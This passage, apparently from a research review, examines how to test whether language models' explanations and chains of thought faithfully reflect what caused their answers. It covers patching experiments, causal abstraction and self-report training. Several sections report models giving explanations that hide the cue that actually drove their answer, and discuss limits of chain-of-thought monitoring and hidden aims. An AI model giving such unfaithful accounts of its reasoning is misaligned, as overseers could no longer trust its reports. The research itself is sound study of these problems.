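The inserted sentence gave the models a definite earlier reason to report, but often there may be no such reason. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report or explanation of a choice as proof that the choice or the reason already existed.

Suppose a user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model says 7. This answer doesn't show that the model had already chosen 7. The state of a standard language model depends only on its fixed parameters and the text so far, so all runs with the same text up to the final question are in the same state. If one run then answers 7 and another answers 3, the difference must have arisen while the model was sampling its final answer, so neither run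 had its own secret number before that.

Shkolnikov tested this with two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and a list of ten numbered options. When the models were told to choose an option secretly, their later answers were spread across all ten. In a control, the text stated that the model's secret choice was number 8, and about 99.9 per cent of the answer probability went to that number. The models can therefore keep to a secret choice when it is written in the text.

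The models' explanations showed the same pattern. When a choice produced by sampling was in the conversation, the explanations fit that choice. When the text had supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the models reported the supplied reason. A reader can't tell from a fluent explanation alone which of these happened.

The same mistake can affect studies of what a model "believes" over time. Shkolnikov discusses earlier research in which a model had to keep a secret concept and researchers asked for it at several points in the conversation. The researchers interpreted its changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov reproduced a similar drift when no choice existed, and the drift almost disappeared when the text contained a choice.

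Decisions made in the open can have the same problem, because sampling sometimes selects an answer to which the model gave a lower probability. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, models read an equipment log and answered a question about it. They sometimes gave the false answer even when they had assigned a higher probability to the true one. If someone then asks why, the model may describe a misreading of the log that never happened.

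The argument has limits. A model that writes private reasoning before replying "DONE" could include a number there, and that number could differ between runs. Shkolnikov also allows that the state shared by all runs may strongly favour one number, such as 7. In that case the model tends to answer 7, but it has not made a particular choice that it later remembers.

### Editing a chain of thought

In a chain of thought, the reasoning text comes before the decision, so researchers can edit the text and check whether the decision changes. This reverses the direction of the dependence test.

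Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, score each step of a chain by its effect on the answer. Their program replaces the step with a fact from the same general subject that is otherwise as unrelated as possible, such as a different piece of arithmetic. The model rewrites the fact in the style of the original step and then continues the chain from there. The score is

s = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

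Here q is the question, a is the model's original answer, r is the original chain and r′ is the chain after the edit. If the edit reduces the probability of the original answer from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. A score of 0 means the step made no difference.

They also use two variants, one that keeps all the later steps unchanged and one that deletes the edited step and everything after it. The results below are for a version of Mistral-7B trained for accuracy alone. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require combining facts.

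| Edit | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the step and let the model continue | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Replace the step and keep the later steps | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| Delete the step and all later steps | 3.95 | 0.21 |

On GSM8K, replacing a step made the original answer about 3 times less likely (a score of 1.16), while deleting the rest of the chain made it about 50 times less likely (a score of 3.95). The edits had little effect on StrategyQA, where the chain added little to the model's accuracy (77 per cent with a chain and 72 per cent without). On GSM8K, accuracy was 50 per cent with a chain and 8 per cent without.

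The variants test different things. If later steps repeat the result of an earlier one and are left in place, the model can still get that result from them, so the earlier step may seem not to matter. This is the problem of overdetermination again. Deleting the rest of the chain avoids this problem, but the score then measures the effect of the whole deleted passage, not of any one step.

Swaroop and colleagues then trained models on reasoning chains disrupted by an inserted fact. Mistral-7B's score on StrategyQA rose from 0.07 to 0.72. They describe this as an improvement in faithfulness, but the score measures only how much the text influences the answer, not how accurately it describes what caused the answer. A model that noticed an irrelevant fact and recovered from it would score lower than one that followed it to a different answer.

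### Copying the last stated answer

Many studies give a model a finished chain of reasoning, corrupt part of it and measure the loss of accuracy. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), such studies may mainly detect where the chain states its answer. Worked solutions in GSM8K typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the last third of a solution changes both the final reasoning steps and the stated answer.

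Corrupting the last third of the text reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97 to 21 per cent when the answer line was in place, while corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce it. After Garcia removed only the answer line, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy from 96 to 92 per cent. Most of the original drop therefore depended on the answer line, so it is not good evidence that the model does its important reasoning near the end.

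Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reasoning | Last line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 100% | 100% |
| wrong | correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| correct | wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The last line clearly mattered more, but the reasoning also had a substantial effect. When the last line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points in one model and about 31 in the other. Garcia emphasises that corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, but in that test the last line was correct, so the model could copy the answer from it.

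Larger models were generally less likely to copy a wrong answer. When the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) did so 30 per cent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1 per cent. Position also mattered. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time when it came at the end of the chain, but only 2 per cent when it came in a heading before the question.

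These results don't show that the models had settled on an answer before they began to reason. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own reasoning and asked for an answer. It was right 2 per cent of the time after one step and 56 per cent after the complete chain. The model used its steps while writing, but often ignored the steps when given a finished chain that ended in a different answer. The last line of a chain is already a statement of D, so changing it overwrites the decision as well as the reasoning.

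Garcia recommends three controls:

1. Check that the model does significantly better with the chain than with the question alone.
2. Record where the chains state their final answers.
3. Corrupt the early, middle and late parts separately.

Removing the answer line is a useful further check, but it can itself lower accuracy. Replacing the line with a neutral sentence reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-7B from 60.6 to 27.3 per cent before any corruption. Garcia therefore also examined 76 problems that the model solved both with the answer line and with the neutral sentence. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97.4 percentage points with the answer line and 10.5 points without it.

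### Scoring only the correct answers

Some studies test only the questions that a model originally answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this choice can distort the result, although it seems sensible because a wrong answer is hard to make worse.

Let C be 1 if the model answers the original question correctly and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if its answer changes as it should after an edit, and 0 otherwise. The difference between the score on correctly answered questions and the score on all questions is

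Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Cov(A, C) is the covariance, which is positive when the model tends to respond properly to edits on the same questions it answers correctly. The formula follows from the definitions, without assumptions about how the model works. The gap is zero if A and C are uncorrelated, or if the model answers everything correctly.

Pan and Pan measured the gap using chains of arithmetic operations. They changed one intermediate value in each task, and a program calculated the new correct answer. GLM-5.3 solved 51.5 per cent of the 1,000 original tasks. It responded properly to 50.7 per cent of all edits and to 58.1 per cent of edits to tasks it had solved. The gap is therefore 7.4 percentage points, which equals the covariance (about 0.038) divided by the share of tasks solved (0.515). Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, of which only the 6.0-point gap was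 statistically significant on its own.

Part of the gap arises because correctly answered tasks tend to be easier. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations the researchers could edit accounted for 42.8 per cent of the gap, and the rest is unexplained.

The edits changed the task, not the model's own written reasoning, so these figures don't measure the size of the bias in studies of edited chains. The formula still applies to any such study, whatever A measures. Here A also partly measures ability, because a model that relied fully on its reasoning but made a mistake in the new calculation would score 0.

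Pan and Pan examined 18 papers and found several different rules for choosing cases. Some analyses kept only correct answers. Another kept cases where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and another kept cases where the model had switched to the answer suggested by a hint. Scores from these studies describe different sets of questions, so comparing them directly can be misleading. When the right response to an edit can be determined, Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case.

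### Easy and hard questions

How much a chain affects the answer also depends on how hard the question is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) put an error in one step of a chain and deleted everything after it, so that the model couldn't copy its original answer line. They then had the model continue. It could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

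They used GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For Gemma 2 9B, errors led to wrong answers more often on the datasets where its ordinary accuracy was lower.

| Dataset | Gemma's ordinary accuracy | Edits that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

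The kind of edit also differed across datasets. The researchers had changed numbers and operators on GSM8K, but on the other two they had inserted false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of edit, Jia and Mu added verbal edits to GSM8K and numerical edits to harder arithmetic.

| Edit | GSM8K | Harder arithmetic |
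|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty increased the effect of both kinds of edit. In a statistical model of all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8 per cent. These shares understate how much the kind of edit mattered on the harder arithmetic, where numerical edits led to wrong answers over three times as often as verbal ones.

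The best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of edit were the same. The share of edits that led to a wrong answer ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in global facts. Llama 3.1 8B had higher rates, but the order of the three datasets was the same. A DeepSeek model trained on reasoning followed errors much less often, and its rate was lower on MMLU than on GSM8K.

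Jia and Mu tested only chains that had led to correct answers, which left 7,691 of 11,390 questions. Pan and Pan warn about this kind of selection, and here it removed a larger share of BIG-Bench Hard than of GSM8K. Automatic scoring also inflated the results on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample from that dataset, two human annotators found that 24 per cent of edits had led to wrong answers, compared with 44 per cent by automatic scoring. The annotators' figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15 and 0 per cent, so the three datasets stayed in the same order, but the differences between them were smaller.

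These results make a chain of thought harder to use for monitoring. On easy questions, a model may reach its answer without the written steps, so an error in them may not affect the answer. On hard questions, the steps influence the answer more, but the model may already have followed an error by the time a monitor finds it.

### Text that matters but leaves something out

An explanation that changes with a stated decision could come from an explainer that sees only the decision. But if changing a chain of thought changes the decision, the text was one of the decision's causes. That is closer to what faithfulness requires, because the reasons in the text had some effect, though the text may still leave out other causes.

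Suppose a lender's model writes a sentence about an applicant's income before it decides whether to approve a loan, and its probability of approving the loan depends on both that sentence and the applicant's postcode.

| Sentence in the chain | Listed postcode | Unlisted postcode |
|---|---|---|
| "Income is sufficient" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "Income is too low" | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Changing the sentence changes the probability of approval by 0.5, whatever the postcode. For an applicant with a listed postcode, replacing "sufficient" with "too low" gives a score of ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, by Swaroop and colleagues' formula. The test correctly finds that the sentence matters, but because it doesn't edit the postcode, it cannot detect that the postcode changes the probability by a further 0.3 when the sentence stays the same. The chain fails Barez and colleagues' completeness requirement, although its only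 sentence did influence the decision.

A chain of thought can also leave out what caused its own sentences, as when the postcode leads the lender's model to write that income is too low. The sentences Hao and colleagues inserted caused the models to omit Einstein, but the models' reasoning did not mention that a researcher had added them.

Conversely, text can be accurate even if it has no influence on the decision. On an easy arithmetic problem, a network might internally carry out the same steps it writes down. Changing a written step would then have no effect on the answer, because the internal calculation would still give the right one. Jia and Mu accept that their test cannot rule this out, since they measured only how much the text influences the answer, not how well it describes the network's internal computation.

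## Tests that intervene inside the network

Each layer of a language model represents every word as a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Researchers with access to the model's weights can record these activations, or overwrite them while the model runs, without changing the prompt. Overwriting them avoids one weakness of prompt edits, which can affect the explanation E without going through the decision D.

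### Activation patching

Researchers call this overwriting activation patching, though they use the term in different ways. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, suggest keeping it for any change to a network's internal activity. They use "interchange intervention" for the case where the new values come from the same network's processing of another input. An interchange intervention has three steps:

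1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save the activations at a chosen place.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but overwrite the activations at that place with the saved ones.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with its normal output for the base.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known patching experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the answer. When the experimenters replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should not have produced California's capital if the feature had been unrelated to the state.

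Patching meets Woodward's first condition on interventions, because the new values replace those the network would have computed. His other conditions are harder to check. A single neuron often helps represent several concepts, so overwriting it may change more than the researcher intended.

Patching can also separate an influence that passes through an intermediate state from one that bypasses it. Let M(x) be the state that prompt x produces, and let E(x, M) be some numerical measure of the explanation, such as the probability that it mentions the postcode. When the prompt changes from x to x′, the two effects are

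Indirect effect = E(x, M(x′)) − E(x, M(x))

Direct effect = E(x′, M(x)) − E(x, M(x))

If M is the decision and the two prompts differ only in the actual reason, causal access requires a direct effect, meaning an effect of the reason on the explanation that does not pass through the decision. This effect is always zero for an explainer whose output depends only on the decision.

### Causal abstraction

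Interchange interventions can also test a hypothesis about a whole computation. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed system, such as a network. The researcher matches each variable in the simple model with a group of neurons. The simplification is exact if changing a variable always has the same result as making the matching change in the network.

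Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about four shapes in two pairs. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which one group of four neurons corresponds to the check on the first pair and another group to the check on the second.

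For example, the base input could be two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the correct output is "false". The source input's second pair could be two triangles. If we copy the result of the second check from the source into the base, the algorithm outputs "true", because the results of both checks are now positive. The network also outputs "true" when we copy the activations of the second group of neurons.

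With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so each check has 81², or 6,561, possible pairs of base and source. Geiger and colleagues verified that their network and algorithm agree on all of these, and on every combination that takes the two checks from different sources. When a network has learned its task from data, agreement is usually incomplete. The standard score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a score of 100 per cent means the simple model abstracts the network exactly, and a lower score means it does so approximately. The score gives numerical form to Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

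Any such simplification involves grouping many patterns of activation under one value, such as "match". Geiger and colleagues compare this to Yablo's pigeon, for which scarlet and crimson both count as red. A grouping that is too coarse will fail some swaps, although one that is too fine can still pass. The method therefore catches one kind of disproportionate cause that a dependence test misses.

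Interchange interventions can settle some questions that no edit to the input could, such as which of the two lenders checks the postcode first and which checks for a guarantor first. If an applicant has both a listed postcode and a guarantor, we can overwrite the result of the postcode check just before the decision, after any search for a guarantor would have ended. The lender that checks postcodes first never looked for a guarantor, so it now refuses the loan. The other lender still approves the loan because it found the guarantor, so the swap shows each lender's actual reason for the original approval.

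### Changing the cue while the answer stays fixed

The hypothesis about the lenders was only about the decision. Eftekharizadeh applied internal interventions to the explanation, using the cue about a domain expert who favours a wrong option. The table shows how the cue affected the three main models across 2,116 questions.

| Model | Rise in choosing the cued option | Explanations that attributed the answer to the cue |
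|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

Eftekharizadeh tested whether the cue influenced the explanations by switching it to a different wrong option while keeping the stated answer at the option the original cue named.

Eftekharizadeh then tried three common ways of showing that the network uses a piece of information, each with its own control.

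**Attribution** is a way to find which parts of the network carry the effect. In earlier work with a different kind of cue, 24 of 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as a random set of similar components. For the effect on the explanation, the leading components recovered 2.42 times as much as random ones on one set of questions. On a separate set used to check the measurement, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0, and the effect was too small relative to its variability. Components can matter because they help produce any fluent text, and a weak effect of the cue is hard to separate from that general importance.

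**Transport** copies activations from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that produces the explanation. Activations from a prompt with the true cue moved the output measure by 0.194, and activations from a prompt with the other cue moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the movement would therefore have occurred whichever option the expert had named, so the 0.194 is weak evidence that the explanation uses what the cue did to the decision. In a version that replaced the cue with neutral text of the same length, the difference between the effects of the two sets of activations was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Activations from a cue naming an option that didn't exist had an effect ten times as large as the real one, although they carried no information about the real options.

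**Recovery** means finding a direction in the network's activity that encodes which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh estimated such directions from some questions and tested them on others. They accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation between cues, so the information was present. To find out whether the explanation used it, he made two separate changes to the model's state. One erased the state's component along the direction, and the other replaced that component with its value under the other cue.

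### Matched nulls and the size of an edit

The control for the third test is a matched null that carries no information about which option the cue named. Let Δ measure how far an intervention moves the probabilities of the explanation's next word, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue in the prompt. If I_C is the intervention on the cue and I₀ is its matched null, then

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

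Only this difference counts as evidence that the explanation depends on the cue.

One null was a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activity. For the other, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels for which option each cue had named, then estimated a direction as before.

Erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect, with a Δ of 0.0028, or 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue. This was reliably larger than the effect of a random direction, so a study with only that control would have reported a positive result. But the null, a scrambled-label direction, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The result therefore failed the test, which required the null's share to be confidently below half. If we take 70 per cent as typical, the null's effect is about 0.0020, which leaves a specificity of about 0.0008.

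The other two models failed for different reasons. Erasing or replacing the cue direction had no detectable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-8B, replacing it had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

A fair comparison also needs edits of similar size, which two directions of the same length may not produce. For example, erasing the first component of the state (3, 1) removes 3, while erasing the second removes only 1. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured how much each intervention changed the state. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical scrambled-label edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the cue edit, so the null did not do well just because its edits were larger. The null was not perfectly matched, however, because scrambling also changed the pattern of option pairings.

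### The one model that passed

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue direction instead of erasing it. The effect was 0.00047 and exceeded both nulls in every repetition. However, the cue edits were about three times as large as the scrambled-label edits and twelve times as large as the random ones, so their larger effect might only reflect their size. The erasure edits were similar in size in this model but had no detectable effect.

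The fourth model also shows that being able to recover a cue is weak evidence of how much the cue affects the model's choices. The cue raised its rate of choosing the named option by only 29.7 points, less than half the figure for Llama-3.2-3B, yet the recovered directions accounted for nearly the same share of the variation (94 per cent, compared with 96).

The failed tests do not show that the explanations had no access to the cue, and Eftekharizadeh claims only "not established" for them. Each edit changed one direction at one position, so it would miss an influence spread over several positions or encoded in a more complicated way. He chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, which is probably near the layer where the network first processes the cue's words and may not be where it uses them. Most edits also left the written explanation unchanged. The models always wrote the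 most probable next word, so a small change in the probabilities usually did not change the text.

A positive result would have been ambiguous too, because switching the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the fixed answer. Some models had originally resisted the cue on some questions, so on those questions they had to defend an answer they had not chosen.

The scale measures each edit against the effect of changing the cue in the prompt, which works only if changing the cue affects the next word's probabilities. So some information about the cue reached the explaining pass, even with the answer fixed. The experiment doesn't show whether this information was the cue's identity or its disagreement with the answer, and whether it came through the state that had shaped the decision or from rereading the prompt.

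### Training a model to report its internal states

Training a model to explain its own answers may tie its explanations more closely to its internal states. Guo and colleagues looked for such a link in the model they had trained to predict how its answer would change without a hint. They paired questions that contained the same hint, where removing it would change the model's answer to only one of them. They copied activations from one question to the other at many places in the network and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its statement about the hint.

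Places where copying had a large effect on the answer tended to have a large effect on the statement too, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in a version trained without a penalty for changing its behaviour, whose statements tracked its current behaviour less well. Guo and colleagues take the high correlation as a sign that the model uses the same activations for both tasks. Part of the correlation could arise because some places matter for almost any output, the problem Eftekharizadeh's controls address, but the difference between the two versions is harder to explain this way.

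In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of self-report that can be checked against a known right answer. They trained models to report internal quantities, such as the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word. On ordinary text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. They then overwrote the neuron's activation with a different value and asked again.

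If the model had been reading the neuron, its report should have followed the new value. For neurons in the later layers, at words well before the question, the reports were no better than chance. The models had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's usual value from other signals correlated with it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. An explanation that is right by luck has the same fault. Comparing reports with true values on ordinary text could not have revealed it.

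Including overwritten values in the training greatly reduced the fault. The models then followed the new values much better, did no worse on ordinary text, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to other positions in a text but not to neurons or layers absent from the training. This is good evidence that a network can learn to report an internal state because of that state, though a neuron's activation is still much simpler to report than the reason for a decision.

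### Removing concepts shared by the reasoning and the answer

In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to chains of thought in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They compared the network's activations when it answered a question directly with those when it wrote out its reasoning first. They described these activations using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them down into a few features from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning, and Wang and colleagues treat them as concepts.

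They first measured how far the two sets of active concepts overlap. The simplest of their three scores is

Jaccard similarity = concepts active in both / concepts active in either

They then removed the shared concepts from the network's state as it answered directly, and measured the fall in the probability of its answer:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removal)

If the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.3, Δp would be 0.5.

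Overlap was generally high across five models and four datasets, but it was a poor predictor of Δp. Wang and colleagues split the cases at the median of each measure, using the overlap score most closely related to Δp. Of the high-overlap cases, 54 per cent had a high Δp, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the two measures were unrelated. In some early layers, higher overlap was associated with a smaller causal effect.

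In one control, removing the same number of concepts active only in the direct answer had almost no effect, even when the edits were the same size. In another, removing the most strongly active concepts, shared or not, had only a slightly greater effect than removing the shared ones. This suggests that the shared concepts mattered, perhaps largely because they included the strongest ones.

A high Δp is weaker evidence of faithfulness than Wang and colleagues suggest. Both passes begin with the same question, and the study included only cases where both ended in the same answer, so we would expect many of the same concepts to be active even if the written reasoning were invented. A high Δp shows that those concepts support the direct answer, but not that the text describes them. In a question about the decline of folk art in Beijing, the shared concepts included examination-style text and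 translation from Chinese to English, which a writer would have no reason to mention in an argument about folk art. Wang and colleagues also note that causally important concepts do not always appear in the chain of thought.

The result also depends on which layer is tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, Δp differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the average or the highest layer, but these could give quite different impressions of the same model.

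### Several internal explanations for one behaviour

Even a perfect score on an internal test may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

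The network was small enough for an almost exhaustive search. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of it, called circuits, that gave perfect answers by themselves. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each one's steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

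The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not bring it close to one.

These counts probably overstate the difficulty. Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit after cutting it out of the network, which shows that it could do the task alone but not that the whole network relies on it. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to large language models. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers, but nobody can search a language model this thoroughly.

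*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any network perfectly if the researcher may use arbitrarily complicated rules to translate activations into the algorithm's variables. In its experiments, even untrained networks with random weights reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy. A flexible enough translation can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Restricting the translation to linear rules helps if the network encodes the variables linearly.

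Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a practical rule from such problems. If overwriting a layer's activations makes a model refuse more requests, researchers can say that this edit changes refusals under the conditions they tested, but they can't yet say it reveals *the* refusal mechanism, because other accounts may predict the same results. Joshi and colleagues compare such accounts to two iron filings, one magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

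How much this matters for faithfulness depends on what the explanation covers. All the interpretations of the exclusive-or network include the same relevant inputs and the same effects of changing either one, but they differ on the steps in between. An explanation such as "the loan was approved because of the postcode" is usually unaffected by these differences because it leaves those steps out. The differences matter for "I first checked the postcode, so I never looked for a guarantor", and for any explanation of a case with two sufficient reasons, where the actual reason can depend on the order of the steps. Méloux and colleagues point out that some people will accept several explanations if each can be used to predict and control the network well enough.

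### Rebuilding a state from its description

Patching experiments take a lot of work, so researchers would like an automatic way to describe a network's internal states in plain English. A natural language autoencoder does this with two modified copies of the model. The verbaliser turns a set of activations into a short description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into activations. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt activations close to the originals. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

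In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that successfully reconstructing activations from a description does not verify the description. In their example, a state is described as being active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be enough for reconstruction. The second part describes what the state does. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activations, regardless of whether the claim was true.

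The decision-only explainer in the lending example has the same defect. Readers can always tell from its explanation, "income is sufficient" or "income is too low", whether the lender approved the loan, but the reason it gives is false.

To test whether false descriptions are harder to reconstruct from, the method's developers deleted single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that claims help reconstruction by being close to the text, not by being true. The trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it.

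The developers do not treat reconstruction as proof either. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt the activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This intervention shows that the state influences the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept such results but note that the results can't always settle which description of a state is right. If an edit about which answers earn a reward changes what a model does, the edited state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, because all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

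Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using such descriptions as explanations. An independent test must be able to refute the description, for example by changing the state and observing the model. Reports should separate the words that identify a state from those that describe what it does, so that readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports. The more harm a wrong explanation could do, the more checking it needs before anyone acts on it. The first condition is hardest to meet where the descriptions would be most useful. If a model had a hidden aim, researchers could edit the state the description identified and observe what changed, but they would have no independent record of the aim to compare with the description.

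## What a stronger test would require

To show that an explanation E is faithful, a researcher has to find out what caused the decision D and compare it with the reason that E cites. To show causal access, the researcher must also find out whether the actual reason influences E other than through D. A series of simple experiments can do both, though no single experiment does.

### A procedure in nine steps

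Joshi and colleagues recommend specifying three things about a causal claim. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes the researcher may make. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the researcher cannot distinguish using those changes. For the claim that the lending model approved an applicant because of her postcode, the estimand could be the change in her chance of approval when her postcode comes off the list, and the intervention class could be edits to her application form. The equivalence class would include the lender that checks postcodes first and the one that checks guarantors first.

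With the claim in this form, the researcher can go through the following steps:

1. State the cited reason as a variable with a contrast, such as "the postcode was on the list rather than off it". This removes claims too vague for any result to contradict.
2. Change the cited reason alone and check D. This exposes reasons that had no influence.
3. Change plausible causes that E does not cite. This exposes omissions.
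4. Change possible redundant causes together. Otherwise a real cause may seem idle because another would have produced the same decision.
5. Vary the level of detail, for instance by replacing "blue" first with "red" and then with "large". This exposes reasons that are too narrow or too broad.
6. Repeat the changes with other values and in other circumstances that E claims to cover. This guards against generalising from one altered case.
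7. Compare cases with the same decision and different reasons, and check whether E changes to match. This exposes explainers that work from the decision alone.
8. Run each version of a case many times. This guards against mistaking random sampling for an effect.
9. Compare each edit with a matched null. This guards against mistaking the effect of editing for the effect of the reason.

Steps 2 to 6 concern accuracy, since they establish what caused D. Step 7 concerns causal access, but it also checks accuracy if the researcher looks at whether the new explanation names the new reason. The other steps serve both purposes.

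Someone also has to decide what E cites, and their method can affect the result. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared a keyword search, a keyword search combined with a language model, and Claude Sonnet 4 acting as a judge. Young objects to single published figures, such as DeepSeek-R1 acknowledging hints 39 per cent of the time, because they make faithfulness look like an objective property of the model. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing in advance how they will decide what an explanation cites.

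A test needs many runs of each version of an application, because a language model's decisions can differ by chance. Suppose a model approves the borderline applicant 60 per cent of the time with a listed postcode and 10 per cent of the time without one. If a researcher runs each version once, the two decisions will differ with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. If the researcher instead changes the applicant's name, which has no influence, the chance of approval stays at 60 per cent, but the two decisions will still differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. One pair of runs therefore hardly distinguishes a strong cause from an irrelevant fact. With 50 runs of each version, the expected difference in approval rates is 50 percentage points for the postcode and zero for the name, and chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than 20.

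### The procedure applied to the lending model

Suppose an applicant has a listed postcode, no guarantor and a high income, and the lending model approves the loan. The faithful explainer reads the application and the rule, and writes "your postcode is on our list". The decision-only explainer writes "income is sufficient".

| Step | Faithful explainer | Decision-only explainer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Postcode listed rather than unlisted | Income high rather than low |
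| 2. Change the cited reason | An unlisted postcode leads to refusal, so the claim is true | A low income still leads to approval, so the claim looks false |
| 3. Change uncited facts | Neither a low income nor a guarantor changes D, so E omits no cause | An unlisted postcode leads to refusal, so E omits a cause |
| 4. Change redundant causes together | For an applicant with both a listed postcode and a guarantor, D changes only without both, which fits "either would have been enough" | Income makes no difference in any combination, so the claim is false |
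| 5. Vary the detail | A different listed postcode leaves D unchanged, so "on our list" is the right level | Neither the exact income nor the income band matters |
| 6. Change the circumstances | With a guarantor, the postcode alone no longer decides the case, and E changes accordingly | Income still makes no difference |
| 7. Keep D, change the reason | For an applicant with only a guarantor, E cites the guarantor | E is still "income is sufficient" |
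| 8. Repeat the runs | Same results | Same results |
| 9. Apply a matched null | Retyping the form with the same facts changes nothing | Retyping the form changes nothing |

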